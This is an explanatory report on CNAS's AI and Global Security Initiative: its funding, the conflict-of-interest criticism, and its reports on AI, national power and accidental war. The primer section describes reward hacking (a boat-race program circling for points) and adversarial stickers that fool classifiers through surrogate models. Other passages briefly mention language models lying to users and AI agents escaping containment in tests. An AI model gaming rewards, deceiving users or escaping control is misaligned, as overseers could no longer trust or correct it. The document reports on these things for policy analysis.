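# The CNAS Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative and Its Reports

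## Who ran the initiative, who paid for it and what it set out to study

The Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative was a research programme of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington that works on defence and foreign policy. CNAS started it in July 2017 to study how artificial intelligence (AI) would change the balance of power between states, the way they fight, and the risk that a crisis between them ends in war. Its main publications were three 2018 reports on AI and international security and a 2021 report on how military AI could start a war by accident.

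Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who had both served in the Pentagon under President Clinton, founded CNAS in 2007. In a paper published the day it opened, they wrote that the United States was and would remain "the preeminent leader in the international community", and could not protect its interests otherwise. Brett Heinz, a critic of the think tank, quotes the paper in Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021). It is still a fair guide to CNAS's views. CNAS recruits from both parties and tells prospective corporate members that it is "led by both Democrats and Republicans", but its researchers mostly argue about how America should keep its lead and seldom question whether it should.

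They write for people who make policy or carry it out. The Air Force's chief of staff, General David Allvin, and other serving officers appeared at the CNAS annual conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, also used to send senior officers to CNAS on year-long fellowships. It stopped in 2026. An annex to its *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) lists 93 cancelled fellowships at 22 institutions, including two at CNAS. The Department of War (2026) said publicly that such programmes "no longer meet the Department's standards for rigor, realism, and mission relevance". Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations also lost two each, so the decision is weak evidence about CNAS in particular.

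### From the launch to the AI Policy Lab

*CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) announced the initiative on 25 July 2017, with Paul Scharre as its head. Scharre ran the think tank's technology programme. He had earlier worked at the Pentagon, where he helped write the first American policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow who had just finished a long report on AI and international security, worked with him. They planned to produce articles, reports and briefings, and to hold an all-day conference on AI that autumn.

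In March 2018 CNAS set up the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense until 2017, co-chaired it with Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Scharre was its executive director. In CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) of the launch briefing, Scharre said the task force would work out how to keep the United States ahead in AI research, help the federal government buy and use the technology, counter malicious uses, keep America's own uses safe and lawful, and help the economy adjust to AI. Work compared AI's importance to that of the Space Race and said he wanted a national AI agency. He expected the task force to finish in 18 months.

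In August 2021 CNAS (2021) named Sarah Sewall as Work's new co-chair and Martijn Rasser as executive director. Sewall was head of policy at IQT, a non-profit investor that finds technology companies for American intelligence agencies. The panel closed in 2023 after five years, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*.

Alongside the task force's work, researchers on CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project* held workshops and commissioned papers on how AI might stabilize or destabilize relations between armed states. They asked how all sides could survive a competition, while the task force focused on how America could win one. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the initiative's home page, lists both as sources for its research, and both purposes appear in nearly everything that followed.

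The initiative gradually gave way to a new project on AI safety and stability, which CNAS (2022) announced in August 2022. The project had three lines of work: preventing catastrophic AI failures, improving the Pentagon's safety procedures, and "compute governance", which means steering AI by controlling the specialised chips that developers need. The project is now called *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* and has five lines of work. Researchers added Chinese decision-making and the use of economic tools such as trade policy, and they widened the first line to cover AI systems that escape human control. They also want compute policy to "preserve U.S. advantage". International cooperation no longer has its own heading, as it did in 2017.

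CNAS later started a forum on AI governance under Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi in November 2023 (CNAS 2023), and its defence staff launched a separate programme on AI in future warfare in March 2025 (CNAS 2025). By November 2026, CNAS was presenting its AI work as the *AI Policy Lab*, which brings together its technology, defence, regional and economic researchers. Scharre, by then executive vice president, is listed first among the Lab's staff. The Lab's recent subjects include AI agents that escaped containment during security tests and Chinese efforts to copy American models.

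### The research agenda and its terms

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* has five parts, all about the AI of the late 2010s. That AI relied on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data without its makers writing out every rule by hand. A system that could beat champions at Go or poker could do nothing else. Specialists call this narrow AI, which performs well only at the kind of task its makers built it for.

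The opening part is about shifts in power. Coal and steel made some countries strong in earlier industrial revolutions, so the researchers asked which resources would gain or lose value in this one, and suggested that large datasets might gain it. They also asked how quickly AI would spread. If it spreads slowly, the first country to develop or adopt it may gain a lasting first-mover advantage. If it spreads fast, a rival can copy the result and save much of the cost. Much of this depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, and not a particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who wrote several of the reports with Scharre, applied this point to arms control at a CNAS event in 2021: "it's not like we had arms control for electricity".

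The list's topics on the character of conflict range from the speed and lethality of fighting to recruitment. Its most ambitious question is whether AI could at some point change the nature of war. Strategists distinguish war's character, meaning its weapons, tactics and pace, which change all the time, from its nature as a violent contest between political wills, which is supposed to stay the same. Asking whether AI could change that nature therefore means asking whether people would still make the decisions.

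The researchers also set out to study crisis stability, a condition in which states in a crisis have little incentive to strike first and can keep control of escalation. They asked how AI might affect the incentive to strike first, the losses an aggressor would face, and leaders' ability to keep a conflict limited.

Under AI safety, the initiative asked how likely a race to the bottom would be, in which rivals cut testing and safety because each fears that the others will deploy first. An enemy can fool a machine-learning system with false data, and a hurried military may not find this weakness until a war. CNAS warned at the outset that an arms race "without any concern for safety would be harmful to everyone".

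The last part, on cooperation, includes the question of which dangers a country can avoid by its own decisions and which need an agreement with others. This may be the most practical question on the list. Much of the later work is about one kind of answer, confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, transparency or agreed rules of behaviour that lower the risk of unintended war without limiting how many weapons anyone has.

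### Who paid

Foundations paid for the work on risk. The largest of them in AI is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The early grants were small. Open Philanthropy recommended $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures for militarised AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* (2020) records another $116,744 for Scharre's research and a planning grant of $24,350.

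It spent more on Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy who was writing about the danger of losing control of advanced technologies. He received $260,000 through Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security* (2017), and Open Philanthropy then recommended a further $400,352 so that he could present his argument to officials at home and abroad.

The successor project received much larger grants. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* (2022) records $5,149,398 over three years, and Good Ventures lists a follow-up of $8,324,325 over the same length of time. These two grants make up more than nine-tenths of the roughly $14.4 million total for all seven.

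Carnegie Corporation of New York, an older foundation with a long interest in nuclear risk, funded the stability work. Carnegie's listing, *Center for a New American Security*, shows a two-year grant from September 2018 for a project on AI and international security. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Scharre thanked Carnegie for funding the 2021 stability report. Carnegie has since paid for "Track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts, with Chinese and Russian participants. CNAS has thus continued to work on cooperation, though mainly where a foundation asked for it.

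Companies and governments mostly support CNAS as a whole. It publishes a list of its donors by size of gift, and the table gives a selection for the year to September 2024.

| Size of gift | Technology companies | Defence contractors | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Amazon, Microsoft | Northrop Grumman | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Google | – | US European Command |
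| $100,000–$249,999 | Meta, NVIDIA, Qualcomm | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX | Japan, Taiwan, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Intel, Palantir | Anduril, BAE Systems | – |
| $25,000–$49,999 | Apple, Scale AI | General Dynamics, L3Harris | Canada, Norway, South Korea |

A corporate partner that contributes $35,000 a year may request two private briefings from CNAS experts. One that contributes $125,000 or more may request six, and may nominate an executive to the Board of Advisors if CNAS's leadership extends an invitation.

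Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the donor list, but people from AI companies have taken part in the work since early on. Amir Husain, a member of the task force, ran SparkCognition, which sold AI to industry and was developing decision-making software with the Air Force. He described its customers and its military business at the task force's launch. In 2026 the AI Policy Lab's adjunct fellows include Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs. CNAS states his job next to his name, so readers can take it into account, but his employer has a large stake in the policies that the Lab studies.

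### The conflict-of-interest charge

Flournoy herself said in 2014, "Every funder has intent. They're giving you money for a reason." She added that a think tank's job is to keep that bias out of the analysis. A February 2021 report by Heinz and Erica Jung for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the ties between officials and business, argued that CNAS had failed to do this. The Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest" At Top National Security Think Tank* (2021) summarises the report's two main cases.

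In 2018 CNAS published a recommendation that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers, an order that Heinz and Jung valued at $33 billion to $49 billion. The publication did not mention that Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21, was among CNAS's largest donors. According to the critics, CNAS's leaders had accepted that writing about a donor's specific product creates a conflict of interest.

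In the other case, which is worse for CNAS, the United Arab Emirates paid it $250,000 for a private study of the international rules on exporting military drones. With the Emirati embassy's approval, CNAS then used some of the findings in a public report that urged the US government to loosen its export restrictions, and did not disclose the payment. *The Intercept* exposed the arrangement in 2017.

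Heinz wrote in Responsible Statecraft that he and Jung had identified 29 defence companies among CNAS's donors, and that an earlier Center for International Policy review of 50 think tanks had found that CNAS took the most money from defence contractors between 2014 and 2019. He also pointed to a 2015 report that supported lifting the ban on American crude oil exports but did not mention that BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell were donors.

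All this is good evidence of poor disclosure but much weaker evidence that money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies also give to researchers who already agree with them. Heinz concedes that the question is open. The Emirati study comes closest to answering it, because a client paid for that specific work and had a say in its publication.

The Quincy Institute, which publishes *Responsible Statecraft* and campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy, has extended the argument to think tanks in general. When it launched a public database of donations, it complained that think tank experts rarely disclose possible conflicts, even when they testify to Congress. Its latest update, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), covers 75 think tanks and counts over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors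 in 2024. About 40% of think tanks name no donors, so CNAS is more open than many. The institute suggests that such money "might explain" support for the 2026 war on Iran, but this is a guess based on the two occurring together.

CNAS spokesman Cole Stevens replied to Heinz in 2021 that the center takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres" to its policy on intellectual independence. Under CNAS's published rules, authors speak only for themselves and CNAS keeps sole editorial control. Each gift comes with a letter setting out these terms. CNAS does not lobby, normally refuses anonymous money (with exceptions for some individuals), and lists its donors on its website every year. But the critics complained about individual reports, and the rules provide only that CNAS "may" acknowledge donors outside that list. Someone reading about the B-21 would have had to check the list to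 learn that Northrop Grumman was a donor.

None of these cases involves the AI reports, on which the donors' interests also conflict with one another. Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and Anduril stand to gain if the Pentagon buys more AI. NVIDIA sells the chips that CNAS's compute researchers want governments to control, and they have said so despite its gift. That is evidence of CNAS's independence from NVIDIA, but weaker evidence of its independence from donors in general, because Open Philanthropy, which gave far more, was paying for that research.

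## How the 2018 reports say AI changes national power

CNAS gave its main account of AI and national power in three reports published between 19 June and 25 July 2018. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote the first. They worked on the other two with several colleagues, including Gregory Allen on both and the China specialist Elsa Kania on the third.

### A flawed technology that states would use anyway

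The first, *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018), is a primer for officials with no technical background. Most of its warnings follow from how narrow AI was at the time.

Narrow AI systems are brittle, meaning they can fail suddenly when conditions differ from those they were trained in. Scharre and Horowitz thought this especially dangerous for armed forces, which can't stage a realistic war to collect training data and so might discover a system's flaws only in battle.

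A learning system may also score well without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. One program in a boat race went in circles instead of trying to win, because hitting targets that kept reappearing earned more points. Similarly, a program defending a military network could take a computer offline to keep malware from reaching it.

Attackers can also deliberately deceive AI systems. Researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An attacker without the classifier's code can watch how it labels images, train another model to behave the same way, and test deceptive images on that model. An army could use such methods to make a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus, or the reverse. In 2018 nobody had a workable defence.

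System accidents come from the way programs interact, even when each works as intended. Two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to more than $23 million. Military rivals would have the added problem that neither wants to show the other its algorithms.

Scharre and Horowitz did not expect any of this to deter governments from using AI. Armies still use computers even though hackers break into them all the time, because the benefits are too great to give up, and the two expected the same to happen with AI. They were right, although the technology has changed a good deal. Large language models are not narrow in the 2018 sense, since a single model can translate, write code and help plan an operation. They also fail in new ways, and some have lied to their own users, as a CNAS commentary in Foreign Policy (2026) pointed out. The Pentagon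 has nevertheless made them available to three million people. Over a million had used them by June 2026, when Scharre (2026) published "Losing the War of the Future," a Foreign Affairs essay on America's shrinking military lead.

### What governments could do with it, and what it could do to them

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), Horowitz, Scharre and four co-authors examined the work of government field by field. In cybersecurity, they expected AI to find flaws in software, which helps attackers as much as defenders. It could also tailor a fraudulent email to each victim, so a small group could attempt what once took a state's resources. Propagandists could pick their targets from people's online behaviour and forge recordings. Platforms could use AI to catch them, but the authors thought forgers too often had the advantage.

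The section on illicit finance is more unusual. The United Nations estimates that police seize about 1% of criminal funds, and one study found that 80 to 90% of suspicious-activity reports had no value. Banks often use fixed rules, such as reporting transactions above $10,000, and criminals learn to stay just below the limit. A machine-learning system could look for patterns of evasion instead.

The list of military uses included sorting drone video, inventing new ways to jam radio signals, predicting when equipment will need repair and passing on orders faster. Intelligence analysts would get machine translation, warnings of unusual activity and, eventually, summaries. They would still have to interpret the information themselves, because the AI of 2018 was bad at understanding text and lacked common sense.

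AI's indirect effects could matter as much as its direct ones. Forecasts of job losses ranged from Forrester's 24.7 million by 2027 to the McKinsey Global Institute's midpoint of 400 million by 2030. The authors worried that people who lost their jobs and could not find others might turn to nationalist politics, and that governments under that pressure might be more likely to end up in a conflict. This argument is the most speculative part of the series. Each step has historical precedents, but the authors did not estimate how often one leads to the next, and they conceded that Western voters were mostly blaming immigration and trade.

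The 2018 reports were more persuasive about trust in evidence. Richard Nixon kept enough support in the Senate to survive two years of investigative reporting on Watergate, and lost it only when the tapes came out. The tapes were decisive because realistic forgery was practically impossible. Once anyone can forge a convincing recording, a guilty politician can claim that genuine evidence was forged.

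### From electricity to aircraft carriers

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (CNAS, 2018), by Horowitz, Kania, Allen and Scharre, makes the main argument about power. It begins by comparing AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear weapon or a battleship. Electricity gave armed forces radar and radio, which transformed warfare, but also electric detonators, which merely replaced burning fuses. Technologies with such broad uses rarely stay in one country's hands, so the paper examines what a country needs in order to use AI well and how quickly its rivals can catch up.

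They suggested six sources of national power but warned that it was too early to be sure. The table compares their reasons with later developments. Those developments come from Scharre's essay, except for the use of Claude during the Anthropic dispute, which comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

| Source of power | The reasoning in 2018 | The position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
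| Data | It has to be the right kind: phone records cannot teach a system to read satellite images | Pentagon offices have seven days to justify refusing a request for data |
| Talent | Skills were so scarce that new PhDs could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year | Over 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands |
| Computing power | Training the best systems takes large amounts of expensive hardware | The US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, after years of tightening controls |
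| Organisations able to adopt AI | Technology is of little use without trained people and a plan | A Pentagon drive to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems produced hundreds |
| Public-private cooperation | Companies lead in AI, and China was better at linking them to its military | The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while using its Claude model in the Iran war |
| Willingness to act | Privacy rules and other limits may rule out useful applications | The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" of Claude; Anthropic wanted limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |

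Cooperation with companies has turned out to be a weakness for the United States. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could disregard the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

How fast rivals catch up depends on how much hardware they need. Training a leading system takes a great deal of specialised hardware, which favours rich countries and companies, but the trained system is software, and a copy may run on far less. Researchers were also publishing their work and giving trained models away, so the authors expected some AI to reach countries that could not have built it themselves.

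Copying has since become a business strategy. In "distillation", a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Scharre credits this with keeping Chinese models only a few months behind the American leaders, at a fraction of the cost. Elbaum (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that a rival does not have to break into the Pentagon's systems to do this, because the models underneath them are already public.

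But even after a model is trained, an army needs computing power whenever it uses AI, and more to adapt a general model to a job such as recognising targets. As an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point puts it, "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen". A country with a copied model and few chips can use it only sparingly. That is a good reason to control chips even if the models leak, and Scharre wants the controls tightened.

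The 2018 reports also predicted which military uses would spread first. Armies everywhere would soon have image recognition because companies everywhere want it. Battle management has no obvious civilian market, so a country that mastered it might keep its lead for longer. This distinction has not held up well. The American military now uses commercial language models to help plan strikes, and Scharre expects China's forces to have equally capable models within months. Secret data and experience using the models are harder to copy.

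The authors thought adoption would probably matter more than invention. Their best example is the aircraft carrier. Britain built the first one, HMS *Furious*, when its battleships made it the world's leading naval power, so its admirals saw aircraft as spotters that would help battleships aim. The United States and Japan, rising powers that expected to fight across the Pacific, realised that a carrier was a floating airfield that could attack with its own aircraft. Within a generation, the carrier had displaced the battleship. Scharre used the case again in 2026 and added that Britain had slowed its own progress further by putting naval aviation under the Royal Air Force.

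The history of the carrier shows that past success can cause inventors to waste their lead. Adoption decides the outcome between countries that can all get the technology, but access still matters. Japan and the United States could build their own ships and aircraft, while a country without shipyards would have gained nothing from a better theory of carriers.

The United States and China are now roughly in that position. Estimates in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* put Chinese open models three to seven months behind, and armed forces take much longer than that to absorb anything new. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) uses autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks in the American system. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, according to Scharre, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Cheap drones need no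 special technology, so the gap is almost entirely a difference in adoption.

CNAS's third report ends with eleven recommendations. Four would have the government build and buy more AI through a national strategy, an updated research plan, more funding and faster purchasing. Three address what AI developers need through education, immigration rules that attract talent, and regulations on data. Another would protect American advantages by preventing theft of intellectual property, restricting exports and screening foreign investment. The other three are to track AI progress abroad, spend more on safety, and develop international norms for responsible use.

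The paper's goal throughout is American leadership. It warns that falling behind would put the country's economic and military position at risk, and even on norms it calls for the United States to "take the lead" with like-minded allies. It also warns that sharper competition could produce a race to the bottom on safety, but none of its eleven items proposes talking to China about that risk.

### Four forecasts, eight years later

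CNAS's second report, published in July 2018, made several predictions specific enough to check. One was that forged audio and video, which still seemed noticeably wrong to untrained people, would probably fool them in less than five years. That was about right. In early 2024 criminals used a video call with forged colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, a 2025 paper by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. The larger concern in the report was that recordings would stop working as proof, and neither result shows that this has happened.

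The forecast about software flaws was also right. Its evidence in 2018 was a contest between automated hacking systems, which mostly followed hand-written rules, and a research technique for guessing which inputs would expose a weakness. By 2026 Anthropic was limiting access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and had given it to selected companies to find and fix them. Officials at the National Security Agency argued that securing the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. They were also testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks, so the same model serves defence and attack, as forecast. Such technology was also expected to reach individuals and small groups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that this would take another 12 to 18 months.

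The 2018 reports said that AI could eventually combine several sources of intelligence and point people to what mattered, though it could not yet grasp the wider context. Project Maven is the best test of what they said about intelligence and targeting. In 2018 it was a Pentagon programme that used neural networks to label objects in drone video, and Google dropped out of it that year. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now does roughly what the reports described. It brings many sources into one display and includes language models. American forces used AI to rank targets and assemble strike plans in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. Scharre calls this probably the first significant use of language models on the battlefield.

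Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any. It is too early to tell from the public evidence, but if the officials are right about over-reliance, Minab was the kind of accident Scharre and Horowitz described in the primer, in which people trust a system without understanding its limits.

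The forecast about jobs is the weakest of the four. It is based on a comparison of McKinsey's estimates of how much work each sector could automate with the ages of the workers in each sector, and it predicts that Americans aged 16 to 24 would suffer most. This method assumes that a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same sector do equally automatable work. It also led to the prediction that education would protect people.

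The evidence so far is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure, which suggests other causes. Even if AI caused the American gap, the exposed occupations include software development, where many workers have degrees, so the prediction may have been right about the age group but wrong about which young people were at risk.

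### Does a lasting lead exist?

CNAS's later writers disagree about how large a lead the United States can have. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel argued that the contest with China will affect not only military and economic power but also the rules of war, governments' power over their citizens, the ethics of genetic engineering and the handling of catastrophic risks. He thought China so unlikely to cooperate on these issues that even near-equality would be dangerous, because each side would lower its standards to keep up. He therefore wanted the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority".

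Drexel's position reverses part of the 2018 argument. Horowitz and his colleagues feared that sharper competition would reduce safety, and they thought lasting leads in a broad technology were rare, whereas Drexel treated a larger lead as the remedy. He also compared AI with nuclear weapons and the space race, but acknowledged that America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union had been very brief, which is a problem for his recommendation. Another critic, in AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either country will get a lead large enough to dominate.

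The best case for Drexel's view depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, have described how an early lead in AGI might become permanent. The leader would use it, invest the profits in better AI, and pull further ahead each time, which did not happen with electricity.

Jacob Stokes took up the question for CNAS in August 2026 in *Superpowers and AGI*, which sets out how Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as AGI emerges. He does not assume that AGI would automatically make either dominant, but he takes the possibility of dominance seriously enough to have said that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify extreme steps to stop China from achieving it, including strikes on data centres. China may not be pursuing AGI, however. In *Competing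 AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim instead to spread AI through the economy as a general-purpose technology. CNAS had recommended a similar approach to Washington in 2018.

Scharre's view has moved in the opposite direction from Drexel's. He wrote in June 2026 that America had lost any "discernible advantage" in new technologies and could not expect to win it back. His main evidence was the Iran war. American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and the defenders sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot missile at a drone that cost $35,000 or less. At most, he hopes America can stretch a three-month lead in AI to 18 months, and he wants the armed forces to use that time to change how they work.

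He probably overstates the case for AI. His three-month figure is an October 2025 estimate for models that anyone can download, and rivals cannot easily copy the models that American companies have since held back. The United States also has far more computing infrastructure than China, as the Modern War Institute article notes. Cheap drones support his argument much better, but even there not everyone shares his alarm. In the same issue, Foreign Affairs' *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), retired admiral Dennis Blair called panic about China's military edge misguided.

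Scharre still holds the 2018 view that adoption decides who benefits from AI, but he is now much less confident that America would start ahead. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, and that AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence budget. In the essay he proposes that the Pentagon track its advanced chips, and how much its staff use them, as carefully as it counts ships and aircraft.

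## How military AI could cause a war nobody wants, and the proposed remedies

The 2018 reports described a contest for leadership in AI that the United States could lose, and Robert Work had compared the technology's importance to that of the Space Race. But in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (January 2021), Horowitz and Scharre called fears of an AI arms race "overblown", because armed forces were spending fairly little on AI and adopting it much as they had adopted computers and networks. They worried more about accidents. A government could end up in a war it didn't want if it rushed an unreliable system into service or misread what a rival's system had done.

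### Is there an arms race?

Many people in Washington saw AI development as an arms race. Around November 2018, Murray wrote in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday* that the United States was "indisputably in an AI arms race" with China and Russia. A year later, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a debate that America was in danger of losing one. Pascal and Hwang (2019) quoted Yang and disagreed with him in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, arguing that a mixture of competition and cooperation with China would serve American interests better.

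Whether there is an AI arms race depends on how the term is defined. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more rivals of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%.

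The United States and China are arguably the kind of rivals that could have an arms race, but spending on military AI does not fit the definition of one. Bloomberg Government counted about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total. Doubling this spending in a year would have increased the Pentagon's whole budget by only 0.7%. Scharre also objected to the word "arms" because most investment in AI comes from companies, which put little of it into weapons.

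That is a good argument against the label, but it doesn't settle much about the danger, because Wallace's test measures spending, and a country can make AI more dangerous by spending less if it cuts testing. Scharre knew this, and thought the rivalry was better described as a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation where many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. If one country automates its forces to react faster, its rival will do the same, and both may end up with no advantage and less control. Scharre called this an "arms race in speed", comparing it to the way predators and prey evolve against each other.

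Talk of a race may itself do harm. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Scharre argued that belief in a race could push every country into deploying unsafe systems, and in 2021 he advised governments to stop claiming that a race exists. He cited no case in which such talk led a government to skip tests. His nearest example is Germany's chemical weapons programme in the First World War, which grew partly out of fear of French research on poison gas.

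AI companies now use the same language. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) described how leading laboratories had moved within two years from promising benefits for humanity to presenting AI as a zero-sum contest that needed the national security establishment's support. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the race to build AGI is more dangerous than the uncertain period before it arrives. Scharre told TIME that a real arms race could follow if countries fail to coordinate through regulation or treaties.

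### How an accident could become a war

The trouble could begin with rushed testing. Armed forces can adopt a new technology too slowly or trust it too soon, and the brittleness of machine learning makes the choice harder. Generals who believe a rival is about to deploy may cut their own trials short. That gives the rival a reason to do the same, so the fear can be self-fulfilling. Horowitz and Scharre thought the pressure behind this race to the bottom would be greatest just before and during a war.

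The best-documented example in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state. That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline at home, not from a foreign competitor. The case is strong evidence that armed forces will skip tests when they are in a hurry, but it gives little indication of how much a rival would add to the pressure.

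Systems that work properly could also cause trouble because they are fast. Chinese writers have imagined a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans, including the task force member Amir Husain, have written about "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat too fast for people to follow, which forces them to leave the decisions to machines. Commanders might hate the idea but still accept it for fear of an enemy who had already done so. An ordinary mistake, such as an attack on the wrong target, could then set off a series of reprisals before any political leader heard about it.

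High-speed trading programs have similarly contributed to sudden "flash crashes" in stock markets. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt a battle between two states. Scharre told Rodriguez that he would like to see circuit breakers in war too. He expects the problem to appear first in cyberwarfare, which already runs at machine speed, while physical fighting is slowed by the need for supplies and transport. Hyperwar is therefore more plausible in a fight between computer networks than in a war over territory.

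The next problem is judgement. A soldier at a disputed border can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not. An autonomous system follows its programming even when its rules no longer make sense, and its programmers cannot foresee every situation, so a government that deploys one in a crisis gives up some of its freedom to change course. They contrasted such systems with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided to ignore a false alarm of an American nuclear attack. Part of the argument is now out of date, because language models can interpret vague instructions. However, a commander would still need to know how a model would interpret them in a crisis unlike any in its training, which is hard to test in advance.

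Leaders may also be unable to call a system back. One reason to make a drone autonomous is to let it carry on when it loses radio contact. But it may then keep fighting after a ceasefire, and the other side may conclude that the offer of peace was a trick. Slow communication led human troops to do the same at the Battle of New Orleans, which the British and Americans fought after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty. A drone's fuel limits how long it can keep fighting, but a truce could collapse within hours.

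Finally, the victim of an accident may not recognise it as one. If an autonomous boat fires on a patrol ship, the ship's government has to work out whether the other country's leaders ordered the attack or the software made a mistake. It may start a war if it mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack, or invite another attack if it makes the opposite error. An aggressor could also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

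Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that human forces already cause several of these problems. Their evidence is mostly analogies, and the drone incidents they cited are mildly reassuring: China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, but neither incident led to war, perhaps because nobody was on board. Horowitz and Scharre also acknowledged that AI could make war less likely if better intelligence helped governments judge each other's strength.

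### What rivals could agree on

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow accepted that they might one day fight, but did not want to do so by mistake. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and required the two navies to consult regularly. Horowitz and Scharre drew on this history for their list of confidence-building measures, which they offered for discussion without endorsing any item.

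Such measures have a mixed record. India and China have several for their disputed border, but their troops still fought there in 2020. However, both sides mostly kept to an understanding not to use firearms, which probably saved lives.

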